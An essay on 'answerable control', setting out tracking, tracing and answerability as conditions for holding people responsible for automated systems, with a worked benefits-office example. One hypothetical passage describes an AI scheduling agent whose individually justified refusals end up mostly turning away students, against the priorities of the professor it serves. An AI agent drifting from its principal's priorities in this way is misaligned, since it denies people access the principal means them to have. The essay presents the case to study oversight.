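# Answerable Control: Tracking, Tracing and Answerability as Conditions for Human Responsibility in Automated Systems

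## The three conditions and where they come from

Answerable control is human control over an automated system that is real enough to keep people responsible for what the system does. "System" here means the software together with the people and rules around it, so a car and its driver count as one system, as do a benefits office and its screening program. Answerable control has three conditions. *Tracking* holds when the system's behaviour changes as the relevant human reasons or facts change. *Tracing* holds when at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. *Answerability* holds when others can legitimately demand that someone give and defend the reasons for a decision, whether or not that person is to blame.

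The three conditions do not require a person to be directly involved in every decision. Direct involvement is also not enough for control, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps to cause the outcome but controls very little. Tracking and tracing come from philosophical work on autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, while answerability comes from moral philosophy and the study of public administration. A puzzle about machines that learn underlies all three.

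### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias asks who is responsible when a learning machine does harm. He starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe how they will behave. By handing over the manual, the manufacturer transfers control, and with it responsibility, to the operator. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes no one is at fault, as when a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Society then absorbs the cost.

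Suppose the vehicle now has a program that learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and uses them to pick its route. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the choice that led to the fall rested on data the vehicle gathered after it landed. Matthias describes a similar case in which an office lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and missing an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but this doesn't help predict who will wait, or when. A machine that learns by trial and error while in service will make errors, and Matthias treats these as a feature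 of the design, although older engineering would have called them defects.

Matthias argues that to be responsible for something, a person must have control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. Nobody has that control over a growing class of machine actions, so he concludes that it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible for them. The result is a responsibility gap, where an automated system causes harm for which no person can fairly bear responsibility. Matthias thought that society would not give the machines up and would therefore have to live with the gap or find new rules. He considered having an expert check every output, but dismissed the idea for one of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, because nobody needs the program where an expert is available.

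The weak point of Matthias's argument is how much control it demands, namely the power to predict and steer the particular act. Yet he concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers, and this concession matters more than he suggests. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) take the same idea much further. They argue that a military commander with enough knowledge and training who sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission is responsible for that decision, even when the weapon unlawfully kills civilians. The commander could have chosen not to rely on the weapon, even though nobody could have predicted the killings. A responsibility gap therefore remains only where no one who decided to rely on the machine had adequate knowledge of the risks.

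Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, doubt that even this is a special problem. They point out that bridges and buildings also collapse without anyone being culpable, and that people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. The reply is that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, so the comparison presupposes what it is meant to show. More recently, Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that existing definitions of "responsibility gap" are defective and proposes replacing the concept with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The older term is still the common one, and it is adequate here as long as it is clear which kind of responsibility is missing.

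### The demand for meaningful human control

The puzzle became a political demand in debates over weapons policy. In April 2013 the British campaign organisation Article 36 published *Killer Robots*, which criticised what it saw as confusion in the British government's position. A minister had assured parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human, provided that its controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied that promising "human control" excludes almost nothing, since a human always sets some parameters of a mission. It called for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack.

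It also said that would require operators and planners to have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reasons any object was identified as a target. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome.

The phrase spread faster than the detail behind it. In the same year, the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns told the Human Rights Council that respect for human rights means people must keep "meaningful control" of weapons in some form, as IBTimes UK reported in *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noticed that people were dropping the words "individual attacks". Some speakers might then mean control over a weapon system and others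 control over its critical functions, so they could seem to agree while meaning different things.

The term "meaningful human control" is still loosely defined after a decade of talks. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that it has no universally accepted definition and no place in existing international humanitarian law. On 18 November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), again called on states to preserve such control. Three days later, the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons closed a review conference without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

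### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drew on the philosophy of free will to develop a theory of meaningful human control. They thought that policy-makers and engineers could not derive rules or designs from a principle that nobody had spelled out.

Philosophers have long asked how people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary physical and psychological causes. Compatibilists answer that they can, provided the causes are of the right sort. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of which causes qualify, based on what they called *guidance control*. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism, or process, that leads them to act is "moderately reason-responsive" and is their own.

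A mechanism is reason-responsive if, across a sufficiently broad range of situations, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Suppose an agoraphobic sees somebody in the street who needs help. He grants that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult. People excuse him because his mechanism recognises the reason but does not respond to it. The imagined alternatives serve only to reveal a disposition of the actual mechanism, so nobody has to show that the person could have brought them about.

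Ownership means having taken responsibility for the mechanism. The person must believe, on proper evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of those effects. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random procedure and cannot afterwards blame the coin. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

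Fischer and Ravizza were writing about individual minds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widen the mechanism to include machines. If a commander acts through a drone, the mechanism consists of the commander, the software and the drone, and Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for a person can apply to the whole system. Reason-responsiveness becomes tracking, and ownership becomes tracing.

For tracking they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On Nozick's view, a person knows something only if their belief would have followed the truth had the truth been different. Applied to a targeting system and the question whether children are present, this gives two conditionals:

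- If children were not present, the system would not report that they were.
- If children were present, the system would report it.

The system must follow reasons as well as facts, so that it would behave differently if the relevant people had morally different reasons. The full condition is that a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. A system that works with probabilities can meet this condition, but someone has to set a minimum level of reliability.

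A system can give correct results while tracking the wrong property. A well-known image classifier separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The idea of tracing starts with the drunk driver. At the moment of the crash the driver is in no state to control anything, yet responsibility runs back to the earlier choice to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the line run back across several people as well as across time. A pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if the cockpit leaves the pilot no way to avoid a collision, through no fault of the pilot's, responsibility may lie with someone upstream. Their condition requires at least one human being, in the system's design history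 or its use, who meets both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, the capabilities of the system and the effects its use may have in the world.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of what the system does.

The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use, and this is most of what makes the condition demanding. In one case, the programmers know a weapon's limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that commanders will take care of that. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. All the necessary understanding exists somewhere in the organisation, but nobody meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap even without bad intentions or an unknown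 defect.

Two limits on the theory matter for what follows. First, a system can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions and still be used to do wrong. Suppose a commander who wants to carry out an unlawful attack knowingly picks a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that both conditions hold and that she is plainly culpable. (Whether her reasons are the ones that ought to count is a separate dispute about whose reasons a system should follow.) Second, they call tracking and tracing *necessary* conditions of meaningful human control but do not claim that the two are sufficient together, which leaves room for a further condition.

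### Answerability comes from elsewhere

Tracing concerns what a person understands and does not directly address whether anyone else can question that person. An engineer may understand a system completely and know that strangers could justly resent her for its effects, yet those strangers may have no way to question her.

The literature on answerability is about being called on to explain one's conduct. The legal philosopher John Gardner, on whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw, held that the basic form of responsibility is the ability to explain oneself, and that people should want to have this ability. In the study of government, Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, the person or body entitled to demand an answer, such as an affected person, a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions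 and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The differences between these accounts are discussed with the test of answerability.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) combines answerability with meaningful human control. It discusses AI agents, which use tools and take many steps on their own to pursue a goal. It argues that the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, must answer for what the agent does even when not at fault, because the principal had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. But this paper, too, gives meaningful human control only two conditions, tracking and tracing, and treats answerability as the form responsibility takes afterwards. The set of three conditions is therefore a synthesis of several sources, and it goes beyond them by making answerability a condition of meaningful control, equal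 to the other two.

Answerability is a separate condition from tracing because an institution can easily have people who are able to explain a system without having anyone from whom others can demand an explanation. One could object that the condition is redundant because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think, tracing already promotes accountability. On their account, tracing requires a doctor who uses a diagnostic program to understand how it works, and requires public officers to remain able and motivated to answer for the programs they use. Tracing does support answerability to this extent, since people who understand a system are better placed to explain it.

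Jovanovic uses the phrase "answerable control" differently in a 2026 preprint, contrasting it with "coherent control" and applying it to systems that stay open to correction by the realities and people they affect. Jovanovic treats answerability chiefly as a property to engineer into the system, through design features such as revision triggers and audits of who bears the burden of errors. In the sense used here, only people can be answerable.

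### Kinds of responsibility and kinds of gap

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and arguments about AI often shift between them. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but his example of a stalled lift is useful for distinguishing these meanings.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. The lift's controller caused the delay, and so, less directly, did the company that built it and the manager who had it installed. A cause need not be a person, and causing a delay does not in itself imply wrongdoing.

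Answerability falls on people. The tenants can fairly ask the building manager why the building has a lift that experiments on its passengers. The manager owes them a reply even if buying the lift was sensible, and the reply may satisfy them completely. To be blameworthy, a person must also have done wrong, with the knowledge, intention or control that would make blame fair, and have no good excuse. A manager who read a warning about half-hour waits and ignored it might deserve blame, but one who had no way of knowing about the waits would not.

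Legal liability depends on what a legal system has decided about who pays or who faces punishment. Some forms, such as strict liability, require little more than a causal link, while criminal liability usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note. The building's owner might therefore owe the executive compensation without having done anything blameworthy, or owe an explanation and no money. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against what they call "legal solutionism". A compensation scheme settles who pays, but not who has to explain the harm or who should have prevented it, and a firm that can easily afford the payments has little reason to change.

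The same two philosophers argue that the responsibility gap is really at least four gaps.

The *culpability gap*, the one Matthias described, arises when something goes wrong that somebody could have avoided, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The example given is a crash of a partly automated car in which the driver, the manufacturer, two software suppliers and a licensing agency all played some part, and the software was still learning from other people's driving. If such excuses accumulate, people have less reason to take care and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People still want someone to blame, and may choose a scapegoat.

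A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program cannot tell the patient why she reached her diagnosis. The gap can exist even if nobody did anything wrong and the diagnosis is correct.

The *public accountability gap* concerns citizens and the agencies that govern them. Caseworkers once had discretion and met the people they decided about. Automated decision-making has moved much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, many of them employed by private contractors, whose work the public seldom sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors that could not or would not say why the systems they ran for American states had misallocated welfare benefits.

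The *active responsibility gap* concerns forward-looking responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. People who design or use AI may not see that they have this duty, or may see it but lack the skill or motivation to act on it. For example, an IT manager may sincerely believe that her products make life more comfortable and that their effects on privacy are not her concern. A soldier may know the law but have had too little training on a new weapon to resist pressure to misuse it.

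These categories overlap, and an unmet duty to prevent harm often leads to a harm that nobody can account for. Their main use is to keep a remedy for one gap from being mistaken for a remedy for all of them. Distinguishing them also corrects a factual error in Matthias, because the problem is older than learning machines. Large bureaucracies and companies have long produced harms to which many people each contributed a little, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Even a fairly simple program can cause the problem when it is used in a large office.

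### A benefits office

In an invented example, an office's AI system screens 10,000 claims each month and flags 500 for suspension. Each flag then goes through a *decision chain*, the ordered human and automated steps that produce one outcome. Four people must sign before the office stops a payment.

| Who signs | What the signature confirms |
|---|---|
| Records clerk | The data match: the records belong to this claimant |
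| Caseworker | The rule applies to the facts on file |
| Supervisor | The batch fits the office's policy |
| Payments officer | The release of the suspension to the payment system |

Caseworkers reverse 10 of the 500 flags. The other 490 receive all four signatures, and the office suspends those claims. The *override rate*, the share of the system's recommendations that human reviewers change, is 2 per cent. That rate alone could result from either an excellent system or inattentive caseworkers. The office is the principal, and the forums are the claimants, the tribunal that hears their appeals and the parliament that votes on the office's budget.

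The numbers and signatures are the same in all three variants below. In each, the relevant reasons come from the benefit rules, which require suspending a claim if the claimant's income is over the limit and paying it otherwise.

Suppose first that the system reads income from the dates on which employers report wages. A fruit picker's employer reports the whole season's pay in one month. The system treats this as a monthly income far over the limit and flags the claim, although the picker earns too little for the limit to matter. The claim would still have been flagged if the picker had earned somewhat more or less, but not if the employer had reported every month. Tracking therefore fails, even though the caseworker applies the rule correctly to the wrong figure. Tracing holds, because the manager who configured the system knows about the flaw and knows that she must answer for its effects.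 Answerability also holds, because she explains to the tribunal why the office kept the system running while it looked for better data, and defends that choice. The tribunal can then judge her reasons, even if it finds them poor.

In another version, the system reads incomes correctly, and its flags change when incomes or the rules change. The vendor's engineers understand how it works, but the vendor has never told them what its customers do with the flags. The manager accepts full responsibility for the suspensions, but she believes the system checks each income with the tax authority. In fact it only compares two files, and the vendor refuses to release the documentation that would correct her. No single person therefore meets both parts of the tracing condition. The answerability condition is still met, because the office keeps the facts and the rule behind every suspension, and an appeals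 officer can show them to a claimant and defend the result without knowing much about the software. The tracking condition is also met for now, but if one of the two files goes out of date, nobody in the office will be able to foresee the effect.

In the last version the system works, and the manager understands it and accepts her responsibility. But the letter to each claimant says only that the claim is "under review". The law excludes screening decisions from appeal and from parliamentary questions. The manager works for a contractor that forbids her to discuss cases, and the office refers every enquiry to the contractor. No claimant, court or parliament can require her or anyone else to explain the decisions, even though a moral philosopher might say that she owes the claimants an explanation. All 490 people may have been over the limit, but none of them can find out why their payments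 stopped.

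## Deciding whose reasons the system should follow

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but the definition does not specify whose reasons, or which ones, are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stipulate only that the reasons must be human, and leave the rest to be settled case by case, based on the system, its chain of command and the circumstances. Two assessors who accept the definition can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same car, because one thinks it should follow only the written traffic rules and the other thinks it should also follow the unwritten conventions of the road. Measurements of the car cannot settle this disagreement because it is a moral one.

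An assessor should therefore list the relevant people and their reasons before looking at how the system performs. Anyone who makes the list afterwards will be tempted to include whatever the system already responds to.

### Drawing the boundary

The list depends on what counts as the system. For a self-driving car, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) includes the vehicle and its operators, the traffic around it, and the legal and political arrangements behind the traffic. Nobody can examine all of that, so an assessor needs a rule for where to stop. A workable rule is to start from the outcome and go backwards, including each device, person and regulation that contributed to it and that somebody running the system could have changed. The weather and a claimant's wages are outside the system and are facts for it to respond to.

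The system being assessed should include what the people in it know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than is in the tank. A crew that knows about the error can still work out how much fuel there is, but a new crew that hasn't been told cannot. An assessor who looked only at the gauge would have to judge both cases the same.

Rules can matter just as much. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, discuss NarxCare, software that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid addiction or misuse. The doctor formally decides whether to prescribe, but if she prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score, she risks legal liability and even the loss of her licence. If the system's boundary includes only the software and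 the doctor, she seems free to disagree with the score, because the boundary leaves out the law that puts pressure on her.

A wide boundary is also dangerous because, with enough people inside it, an assessor can nearly always find someone whose reasons the system follows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to pass without always following its operator's reasons if it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of others, such as designers or legislators. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio limit this in medicine, arguing that lawmakers are too remote to account for the particular responsibilities between a doctor and a patient, so the doctor must have control as well. The same seems right wherever a professional has to judge an individual case.

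### Listing the people

Once the boundary is drawn, the assessor can ask who set the system's purpose, who wrote its rules, who built it, who operates it and who is affected by the result. Those affected are the easiest to leave out. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn that people confuse relevant reasons with dominant ones, meaning the reasons of those with enough standing to be heard.

NarxCare shows how this happens. The full list of inputs to its score is not public, but according to research the paper cites, they include a criminal record and a long journey to a pharmacy, which may only mean that the patient lives in a rural area. One hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of a high score, without giving her a chance to explain. Her record later turned out to include her pet's medication.

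Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways such reasons are lost. Staff may treat patients as a source of records and test results, and never ask about what only the patients know. Patients may lose the confidence to contribute if staff repeatedly disbelieve them. Others could still speak, but hold back because they expect nobody to understand or care.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Clinicians in one study reported refusing prescriptions to new patients with worrying profiles, except for acute conditions that they could verify. But the claim that patients silence themselves because of the software is mostly inference. *Privilege Under Review* (2026) calls for better support for claims of epistemic injustice in health AI, meaning an unfair loss of standing as a source of knowledge. It also questions the assumption that such injustice conflicts with meaningful human control. An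 assessor can leave that argument open, because the fact about the pet's medication was relevant whether or not the woman suffered epistemic injustice. The practical lesson is to ask affected people directly and record their answers in their own terms, since designers tend to discard what does not fit their framing of the problem.

### Near and distant reasons

One person usually has many reasons for the same act. For example, a driver may want her car to steer right so that she can leave the motorway, get home, have an early night and do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank such reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. *Proximal* reasons, like the intention to steer right, are simple and close to a single act. *Distal* reasons, such as plans, values and laws, are more complex, usually further away in time, and explain many acts at once. The ranking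 is relative, so a steering command to a vehicle on Mars is proximal compared with the purpose of the mission, however long the signal takes.

The scale also helps identify the relevant people, since different people tend to hold reasons at different points on it. Drivers mostly supply proximal reasons, while governments supply distal ones through legislation. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) observes that a car's design determines whether it responds more to the driver or to people further up the chain, although the study covers only the driver. According to *CARE-Drive* (2026), some recent automated-driving systems already start from an explicit list of people and their reasons, then choose the path that best reflects those reasons.

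Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the scale for dual-mode cars, which either a person or the software can drive. Such a car can respond perfectly to every proximal reason, turning when the driver turns the wheel, slowing when she brakes, and switching modes when she tells it to. It can still fail to carry out her plan for the trip. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the software failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so it was responsive to his proximal reasons. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car had no way to act on that intention once he stopped paying attention. It could have been designed to slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings, but it wasn't. More automation would have given him more control here, which is a problem for the view that control depends on how much the human does.

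The same failure can build up over many small decisions. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI agent that handles the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. Each time the agent declines a meeting, the refusal is justified on its own, for example because the slot is already taken. But by the end of the week, most of the refusals have gone to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The professor regards mentoring as one of her main duties and would reject this pattern as soon as she saw it, but she could not see it from any single refusal.

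Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple rule, as an illustration, for conflicts between near (proximal) and distant (distal) reasons. The system sets aside any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then follows the most proximal of those that remain. In their example, Lucy chooses to drive home by hand through fog, and the car lets her. When she fails to notice a wreck in her lane, the car steers around it, because her plan to get home safely takes priority over her intention to drive straight on. Her neighbour John sees the same wreck and wants to drive past. His car takes control, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his wish to get home.

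Many readers will be happy with Lucy's car and uneasy about John's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that other rules could give drivers more freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should follow. The scale measures how distal a reason is, which is a poor guide to how important it is. A government's wish to cut spending is more distal than the fact that a particular claimant qualifies for a benefit, but that is not a good reason to stop her payments. An assessor should use the scale to find reasons that would otherwise be missed, and rank them by some other means.

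### Good reasons and mere motives

Some of the reasons on a first list will not belong there. In 2022 Veluwenkamp objected that writers on tracking had been using "reasons" to mean intentions, plans and whatever else moves people to act, which are *motivating* reasons. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

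Veluwenkamp's argument starts from the theories of individual responsibility on which meaningful human control depends. Those theories aim to explain, among other things, why an addict overcome by a craving lacks control. She acts on a motivating reason, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her, so she would have control if responding to motives were enough. But she cannot act on her good reasons for stopping. Responsiveness to reasons must therefore mean responsiveness to normative reasons, and a theory that extends the idea to machines has to keep that meaning. Baum and colleagues agree, and add that the distinction between motivating and normative reasons is independent of the proximity scale. For example, a life plan may be only a motive, while a child on the road is a normative reason to brake now.

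On this reading, tracking fails in the case of the commander who knowingly picks a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because the weapon follows only her motives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought tracking was satisfied in this case. The failure does not excuse the commander, since she chose the weapon.

Kozlovski thinks that the normative reading can go too far. A self-driving car that ignores bad motives would rightly refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for a passenger who wants revenge. But suppose a gambling addict tells the car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Kozlovski considers a proposal from other researchers for a "moral operational design domain", an explicit limit on the moral questions that a system weighs. The limit might forbid driving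 on lawns except in emergencies, and also bar the car from judging its passenger's destination. Veluwenkamp has a natural reply, which is that an adult's right to choose where to go is itself a normative reason. Either way, somebody has to decide in advance which moral questions the car should not weigh, and the assessor should record who decided.

Veluwenkamp also raised a problem for supporters of the framework who think that tracking helps to show who is responsible. They argue that the people whose reasons the system follows are the people in control, but this works only if reasons belong to particular people. Classical utilitarians hold that everyone has the same moral reason, which is to bring about as much happiness as possible. Philosophers call such reasons *agent-neutral*. A car that responds to such a reason responds equally to the driver's reason and the designer's, so its behaviour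 cannot show which of them is responsible. Defenders of the framework could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but many moral philosophers would disagree. They could instead go back to tracking motives, but they would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the claim that tracking identifies who is responsible and to use tracing for that instead.

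### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues think tracking can still determine whose reasons the system should follow. On their account, people have reasons through their roles. The professor in their example must keep unpublished work confidential as a member of her university, and must make time for students as their supervisor. The ultimate justification for confidentiality may apply to everyone, but the duty to protect this manuscript falls on her, so an agent that follows that reason is following hers. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone holds a suitable role.

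The reply works well for ordinary institutions, where most duties come with a job, but it is less clear what happens when roles conflict. Suppose the professor owes her funder a report on the same day that a student urgently needs her time. Both demands come from her own roles, so the reply identifies her as responsible whichever one the agent puts first, but it doesn't settle which one that should be. Baum and colleagues expect her to set priorities beforehand, in a written agenda for the agent, and to specify when it must hand a decision back to her. They add that she may not recognise some of these choices as hers until she sees what the agent has done. For example, she may realise that her own standard of confidentiality is stricter than her university's only after the agent has forwarded half a dozen manuscripts.

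The case is harder if two people hold the two roles. Suppose a grants manager is in charge of the report, the professor is in charge of the student, and one agent manages a calendar for both. Whatever the agent does, it will follow one person's reason and override the other's, and neither person chose that ranking. Responsibility depends on who had the authority to choose it, perhaps a head of department. If nobody had that authority, Veluwenkamp's problem recurs, even though every reason on the list belongs to someone. A list of people and reasons is therefore incomplete unless it also includes who may settle each conflict.

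### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Even a person with full authority and all the facts may find that the reasons do not settle the choice. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. It occurs when the reasons make neither of two options better but do not make them equally good either. In the standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would decide the matter, and for most people it would not.

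Kozlovski's example for AI is a commander who has to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages. History offers precedents for both negotiation and harsh punishment, and the commander has to balance deterrence against reconciliation, which have no common unit of measurement. If a programmer gave every consideration a numerical weight so that software could calculate the best response, the result would be falsely precise, and more data or computing power would not help.

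None of the earlier proposals removes this problem. Good reasons can leave a choice open just as motives can. A moral operating domain reduces the number of questions but leaves some of them open. Kozlovski also argues that the proximity scale would need a numerical value for each reason, which assumes the missing unit. This objection is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who wanted only to order reasons by distance, but that ordering does not show which reason is weightier either.

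An assessor of tracking therefore cannot always demand one correct output. Where the reasons do not favour a single option, tracking can require only that the system choose an acceptable one. Something other than the listed reasons must then select among the acceptable options, and Kozlovski describes two candidates. One is *precisification*, in which somebody picks one of several legitimate definitions of a vague standard and applies it. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that a person can create a new reason for an option by committing herself to it. Kozlovski leaves open whether either can work for AI. Precisification looks like the better choice for a public office, because everyone can read a published definition. Commitment suits a person choosing a career, but a claimant's payments should not depend on what a particular caseworker has committed herself to.

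Tracing becomes harder too. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A when the reasons do not favour either A or B. The doctor asks why, and the system cites A's age. This is a genuine reason, but others favoured B, so it does not explain the choice between them. Kozlovski thinks such an explanation may be enough to show that nothing improper influenced the decision. It is not enough for the doctor to justify the choice or adopt it as her own judgement. For that she needs to know what trade-offs the designers built in. A doctor who can see that both options are reasonable may also stop questioning the system, and so gradually lose control of decisions made in her name. One suggested remedy is for systems to make no recommendation in such cases, but they will be of little use if the cases are common.

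How common they are is uncertain. Kozlovski believes they are widespread, but offers mainly philosophers' examples as support and calls for real case studies.

### The benefits office makes its list

The office's boundary includes the screening program, the vendor's engineers, the manager who configured the program, the four people who sign, the benefit rules and the letter to the claimant. Employers' reporting dates are outside it, but the office has to allow for them. Three people are enough to show how the list works: the minister in charge of benefits, who never sees a claim; the caseworker, who sees one at a time; and the claimant, who is affected by the result.

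| Person | Proximal reasons | Distal reasons | Motives to strike out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | None, since single claims are not the minister's business | Pay people who qualify and nobody else; stay within the budget that parliament voted | Announcing a fall in fraud before an election |
| Caseworker | This claimant's income is, or is not, over the limit | Apply the rules equally to everyone; hear the claimant's side | Clearing the queue before the weekend |
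| Claimant | The figure on file is wrong; the rent is due on Friday | Be able to plan on a steady payment; get the same treatment as others | Wanting to be paid while knowingly over the limit |

The last column applies to everyone, including the claimant. It also reveals a problem an interview might miss. If the minister's staff tell the vendor they want "more flags by spring", they have passed on a motive, and a program that responds to it, even perfectly, is following the wrong thing.

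Some conflicts on the list are only apparent. In the fruit picker's case, the file wrongly treats a season's pay as one month's income. The rule concerns what the picker actually earns, so applying the rule and listening to the claimant both favour payment. The caseworker can settle this alone by correcting the figure.

The minister and the claimant have conflicting reasons about when to stop an incorrect payment. The minister has a budgetary reason to stop it at once, while the claimant needs some warning before the rent is due. Suppose the benefit rules do not mention notice. A caseworker who delayed some suspensions out of sympathy would treat claimants unequally, and the payments officer has no authority over the question. The minister may settle the question by regulation, within the law parliament has passed, and a tribunal may decide whether the result was lawful in a particular case.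 Because the minister is a party to the conflict, claimants should have a chance to object before the regulation takes effect.

In another case, the reasons don't settle what the system should do. A roofer earns well from April to September and almost nothing in winter. He is over the income limit for part of the year if the office averages his income over three months, but never if it averages over twelve. The shorter period directs money to people when they need it, and the longer one treats him like a neighbour who earns the same total in equal monthly amounts. Both are defensible readings of "income", and no further fact about the roofer will show that one is correct. The minister should choose a period, publish it and give the reason. Otherwise an engineer at the vendor will have to choose, because the program cannot run without a number.

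## Testing whether the system tracks those reasons

With the list of reasons settled, an assessor can turn to what the system does. Tracking is a claim about what would happen if things were different, so a record of past decisions cannot establish it, however long the record is. For each reason on the list, two conditionals have to hold:

- If the reason were absent, the system would act otherwise.
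- If the reason were present in slightly different circumstances, the system would still act on it.

Suppose a benefits office stops a claimant's payments because her income is over the limit. If she had earned less, the office would have to keep paying her. If she had earned the same amount from a different employer, or been paid weekly instead of monthly, it would still have to stop the payments.

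### Why good results are not enough

Both conditionals come from Nozick's theory of knowledge, which tries to separate knowing something from being right by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each one failing. Smith believes, from a tea-leaf reading, that the cat is on the mat. The cat is there, but Smith would have believed it even if it weren't. Whenever Johnson wears a green shirt, Jones believes that it is Friday. Today is Friday and the shirt is green, so Jones is right, but if Johnson had worn a red shirt, Jones would have thought it was some other day.

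A system can be right in this way on a large scale. Suppose the office's 500 monthly flags are all correct and miss nobody. A program that flagged no one would still be right about 9,500 of the 10,000 claims, an accuracy of 95 per cent, without responding to anything in them. Average accuracy mostly reflects the common cases, but many of the reasons on an assessor's list matter only in rare ones.

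*Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington, 2020) helps explain the phrase "slightly different circumstances" by comparing Nozick's theory with David Lewis's theory of causation. Lewis generally considers only the closest possible situation in which the cause is missing. Nozick considers a range of nearby situations, so the link between the fact and the belief has to survive minor changes. If an assessor lowers one claimant's income and the flag disappears, income mattered to that claim. To show that the program responds to income dependably, the assessor has to test a varied set of claims.

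Barrington gives 13 counterexamples to Nozick, who has had many other critics. Most of their objections concern what it takes to know something, which an assessor doesn't need to settle, but one case is relevant here. A patient chooses a medical test that a mass of evidence has discredited. By an extraordinary coincidence, the evidence is misleading and the test is very accurate, so the patient's belief in the result tracks the truth. Barrington denies that the patient knows the result. An office that installed an untested program, and happened to get one that responded to every relevant reason, would be in much the same position. This is a good reason to require, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do, that a system be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive.

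### Building matched cases

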